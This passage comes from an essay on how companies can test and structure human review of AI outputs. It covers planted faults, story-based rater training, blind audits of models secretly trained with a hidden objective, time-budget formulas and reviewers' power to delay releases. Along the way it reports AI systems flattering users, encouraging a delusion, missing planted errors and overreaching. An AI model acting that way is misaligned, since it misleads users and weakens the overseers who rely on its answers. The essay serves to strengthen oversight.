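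Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, proposes a way to do the latter. She argues that "human oversight must be procedural" because people may accept fluent output or defer to authority. In her procedure, someone checking an AI system's judgment first establishes the right answer independently and keeps a verified version of the case. They then change one fact, compare the system's response to an ordinary request with its response to an explicit audit, redo the calculations, find where the system's reasoning went wrong, and record the conditions.

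She tried this on the free version of ChatGPT in July 2026, using her own prompts about an undergraduate chemistry experiment. One altered version gave a volume as 2.75 litres instead of 2.75 millilitres. ChatGPT's initial response didn't flag the error, used the wrong volume in a plausible calculation and included praise for the product's purity. Across five altered cases, ChatGPT identified three errors at first and the other two after the user said that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong. After identifying the wrong unit, it still gave the wrong yield.

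The demonstration included only six conversations and no human reviewers, so it can't show that a procedure makes people more vigilant. Lavinda also planted the errors in what the AI received, not in a queue of work for people to check. But two features of her method would improve tests of human reviewers. The first is an unaltered version, which shows whether reviewers also flag sound work. ChatGPT raised unsupported doubts about her correct case, which a test containing only errors would have missed. The second is separate scores for noticing and repairing an error, which prevent a company from mistaking one for the other.

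#### What planted faults cost

Suppose a company plants a fault in one reply out of 20, and a rater reads 400 replies a day. She spends about 5% of her time on replies with planted faults. If her true hit rate is 60%, her 20 planted faults give a daily estimate that could easily be off by 21 percentage points in either direction. After five days, the margin is about 10 points. If the company wants separate figures for five kinds of fault, it needs five times as long to get the same precision for each.

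Someone must also write new faults regularly and remove them before the ratings are used to train a model. Hidden tests are a form of monitoring, so they might reduce raters' goodwill, but Riz à Porta and colleagues expect regular feedback to motivate screeners. Raters would have less reason to feel insulted if the company announced the tests in advance and applied them to everyone.

### Using stories and questions instead of lists

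A list of warning signs doesn't explain how they fit together. Bierstaker, Downey and colleagues (2018) compared checklists with one-page stories, based on real enforcement cases, of how a company had committed fraud. The stories address both narrowed attention and the lack of knowledge that stops people from recognising a fault they have seen.

According to *Effects of Stories and Checklist Decision Aids on Knowledge Structure Development*, novices who read stories organised their knowledge more like experts than novices who read checklists did. In a second experiment, auditors who read stories also made judgments closer to those of experts. Bierstaker, Hanes Downey and colleagues (2022) report in *Fraud Risk Assessment* that one of the four largest accounting firms changed its fraud training as a result.

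The experiments measured how closely judgments matched expert opinion, and experts can also miss new kinds of fraud. Still, a story could teach people who rate AI replies something a criterion can't. It might follow the man with the radio over several weeks, as a series of encouraging replies leads him to stop seeing his family. A rater who had read the story might recognise the same danger in a reply to someone who believes he has invented a perpetual motion machine, even if that reply shared no words with those in the story.

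A single vivid story might make raters look for repeats of what it describes, much as annotators copied the examples in their guidelines. Several stories with different settings should reduce that risk. Reading a story takes a few minutes during training, much less time than scoring a criterion on every reply.

Another alternative is to give reviewers something to investigate. Airport staff who look for deceptive passengers have often relied on supposed behavioural signs of deception. Ormerod and Dando instead trained security agents to test whether passengers' accounts of themselves were true. An agent might ask a man who says he is an architect about the last building he worked on.

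Ormerod and Dando's *Finding a needle in a haystack* reports a double-blind randomised trial at international airports. Agents who tested passengers' accounts caught 66% of the deceptive passengers, while agents who looked for behavioural signs caught less than 5%. The gap is large, but the researchers had an interest in the outcome, since a company called Controlled Cognitive Engagement markets their products, according to their 2015 slides.

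Much of the gap may come from the old signs, which the researchers say lacked a sound basis. A good list might have done far better. The trial also compared one procedure with another, so it isn't evidence for unaided intuition. But it suggests that people can detect more by testing a claim than by watching for signs that it's false, and people reviewing AI can often run such tests. Someone checking a coding agent can ask which input would break the program, then try it. A rater can ask what would probably happen if the man followed the chatbot's advice.

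Reviewers could also read from different points of view, with one reading the radio reply as the man's doctor would and another as his sister would. This would spread attention across more kinds of harm than giving everyone the same form, but it requires several people per reply and makes their ratings harder to compare.

### Giving open search to other people

A company can keep rubric work from competing with open search by giving the two tasks to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports this split when one task is much easier to measure than the other. The people doing open search then have no rubric scores to protect, so those scores don't divert their effort. If they also work without the rubric, its criteria can't narrow their attention.

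A blind audit can test whether such investigators are good at finding hidden problems. One team secretly trains a model to pursue an unwanted objective. The investigators examine the model for a fixed amount of time with their usual tools, then report what they think is wrong. A judge compares their report with the actual objective. Some audits should use ordinary models, because investigators who know that something is hidden will search harder than they would before a routine release, and may report a problem in any model.

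Investigators also need freedom to choose where to look. Suppose 20 of 1,000 agent sessions contain a serious failure and there is time to read 100. A random sample would include two of the 20 on average. An experienced investigator whose picks are three times as likely to contain a failure would see six. But she might keep returning to the kind of failure she knows best, and she couldn't use her sample to estimate how common failures are overall. Assigning perhaps a quarter of her 100 sessions at random would provide that estimate and give her a chance to find failures she didn't expect.

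The main cost is paying skilled investigators whose work produces little on most days. An investigator may spend a week on a sound model and find no faults, so managers who judge her by the number of faults she reports will encourage her to exaggerate. They could instead judge her by her notes on what she tried, and use occasional blind audits to check whether her methods work.

### Dividing a fixed amount of time

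Most companies have to take the time for open search from something else. A simple formula shows when this is worthwhile:

chance of finding a failure = 1 − exp(−t/τ)

Here t is the time spent looking and τ (tau) is the average time needed to find a failure of that kind. The formula assumes that, until the failure is found, each minute of searching is equally likely to find it. A reviewer who searches for τ minutes has a 63% chance of finding the failure.

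Suppose a release reviewer has 120 minutes, and τ is 30 minutes for listed failures and 60 for unlisted ones. If she spends all her time on the list, she finds 98% of listed failures and, by assumption, no unlisted ones. If she moves 30 minutes to open search, she finds 95% of listed failures and 39% of unlisted ones. The table shows how this changes with τ. All the numbers are illustrative.

| τ, listed | τ, unlisted | Listed failures found in 120 minutes | Listed failures found in 90 minutes | Unlisted failures found in 30 minutes |
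|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 | 98% | 95% | 39% |
| 30 | 240 | 98% | 95% | 12% |
| 60 | 60 | 86% | 78% | 39% |
| 120 | 60 | 63% | 53% | 39% |
| 120 | 600 | 63% | 53% | 5% |

In the first row, the reviewer loses very little because she had already found nearly everything on the list. The change is worthwhile unless listed failures are more than about 12 times as important in total as unlisted ones, counting both how common and how harmful they are. If the two kinds are equally important, she should go much further and spend about 66 of the 120 minutes on open search.

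The result is reversed in the last row, where reviewers are still finding listed failures at the end of the two hours, and unlisted ones are so hard to find that half an hour of open search rarely reveals any. Open search is therefore worthwhile only if unlisted failures are at least twice as important as listed ones. A company can estimate τ for both kinds by planting faults and recording when reviewers find them. If reviewers hardly ever find anything in the last half-hour with the rubric, it makes sense to move that half-hour to open search.

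Assuming that she finds no unlisted failures without open search exaggerates the benefit. If she sometimes comes across them while using the list, with a τ of 240 minutes, she would find 39% of them without open search and 58% after moving the 30 minutes to open search, a gain of 19 points instead of 39. The gain also shrinks if she lacks the knowledge to recognise some failures, because more time won't help her find those.

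The formula also leaves out false alarms. If one reply in 1,000 has a serious unlisted failure, and open search flags 60% of those replies and 2% of all the others, only about one flag in 34 will be right. The time spent checking the other 33 should come out of the same budget.

### Rules that reviewers can change

Reviewers may be more willing to follow a rubric if they helped write it and can depart from it for a good reason. This design mainly addresses lost motivation. A rater who can write "this reply passes, but it encourages a delusion" has less reason to think her employer only wants the boxes filled in. In experiments on the legitimacy of controls, people resented a restriction less when they could see a fair reason for it, which supports the general idea.

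Raters would try a draft rubric on real replies and propose changes before it took effect. Once it did, they would score every item to keep results comparable, but could also attach a concern or recommend a different verdict. A named person would have to answer each concern by a deadline, and the company would revise the rubric if the concern was sound. The company would also regularly remove items that no longer helped raters find problems.

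Helping to write the rules doesn't necessarily make people more careful. In Yan's experiment, people who set standing rules for an AI assistant later blocked less of its overreach than people who decided on every action. The rule-setters wrote their rules once, before they had seen the assistant do anything. Raters who revise a rubric after finding its gaps might react differently. A company should measure what these raters catch as well as ask whether they like the arrangement.

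The person who receives the concerns also needs the authority to act on them. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can create an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so. They distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, which can lead to retraining or redesign. A rater who marks down a flattering reply changes only one score unless she can report the problem to someone at the systemic level, who can address the tendency that produced the reply. In the GPT‑4o release, testers' unease reached the people in charge, but no rule required them to act on it.

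A workable rule might let any two reviewers delay a release for 48 hours while a separate team investigates. Some delays will turn out to be needless, and managers will feel pressure to appoint reviewers who seldom ask for them. Such appointments would be harder to hide if the company shared the number of requests and the findings of each investigation with its staff.

### When rules do better than discretion

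All of these designs give reviewers more freedom, which people often use badly. Kahneman and colleagues cite a large body of evidence that unstructured job interviews have very little predictive value, and dozens of studies in which structured interviews led to more accurate decisions. They also report that when organisations compare evaluations by professionals who are supposed to be interchangeable, the evaluations often differ by 50% or more. If AI reviewers are equally inconsistent, letting them overrule a rubric could replace a known gap in the rubric with random error.

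This is a good reason not to let reviewers change the scores of listed items whenever they disagree with them, but a weaker reason not to let them add what the rubric leaves out. An average of six trait scores can't reflect a seventh trait, however well that trait predicts performance. In the army interviews, the average and the intuitive prediction combined were more accurate than the average alone, so the interviewers apparently knew something that the six scores didn't capture.

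Rules also have an advantage in hiring that they lack in AI review. An army can learn from thousands of recruits which traits predict success and adjust its scores, but nobody can fit a rule to a kind of failure that hasn't happened yet. A company should probably trust the rule over the reviewer for listed failures with a long record, but it has no rule for unlisted ones.

Letting people overrule a rubric to stop a release can be justified with less accurate judgment than letting them overrule it to allow one. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model does ten times as much harm as delaying a safe one. A reviewer who wants to hold a model that passed the rubric then needs to be right more than one time in 11 for her objections to do more good than harm. A manager who wants to release a model that failed needs to be right more than ten times in 11. A company could therefore allow reviewers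 to stop a release without allowing anyone to waive a failed test.

A record of these decisions would show whether the reviewers deserve the power. If investigators confirmed 8 of 40 objections, the reviewers would be well above the required one in 11. If they confirmed only one, the company would have grounds to demand more evidence before the next delay. It should be slow to do so, though, because an investigation can miss the same fault that the rubric missed.
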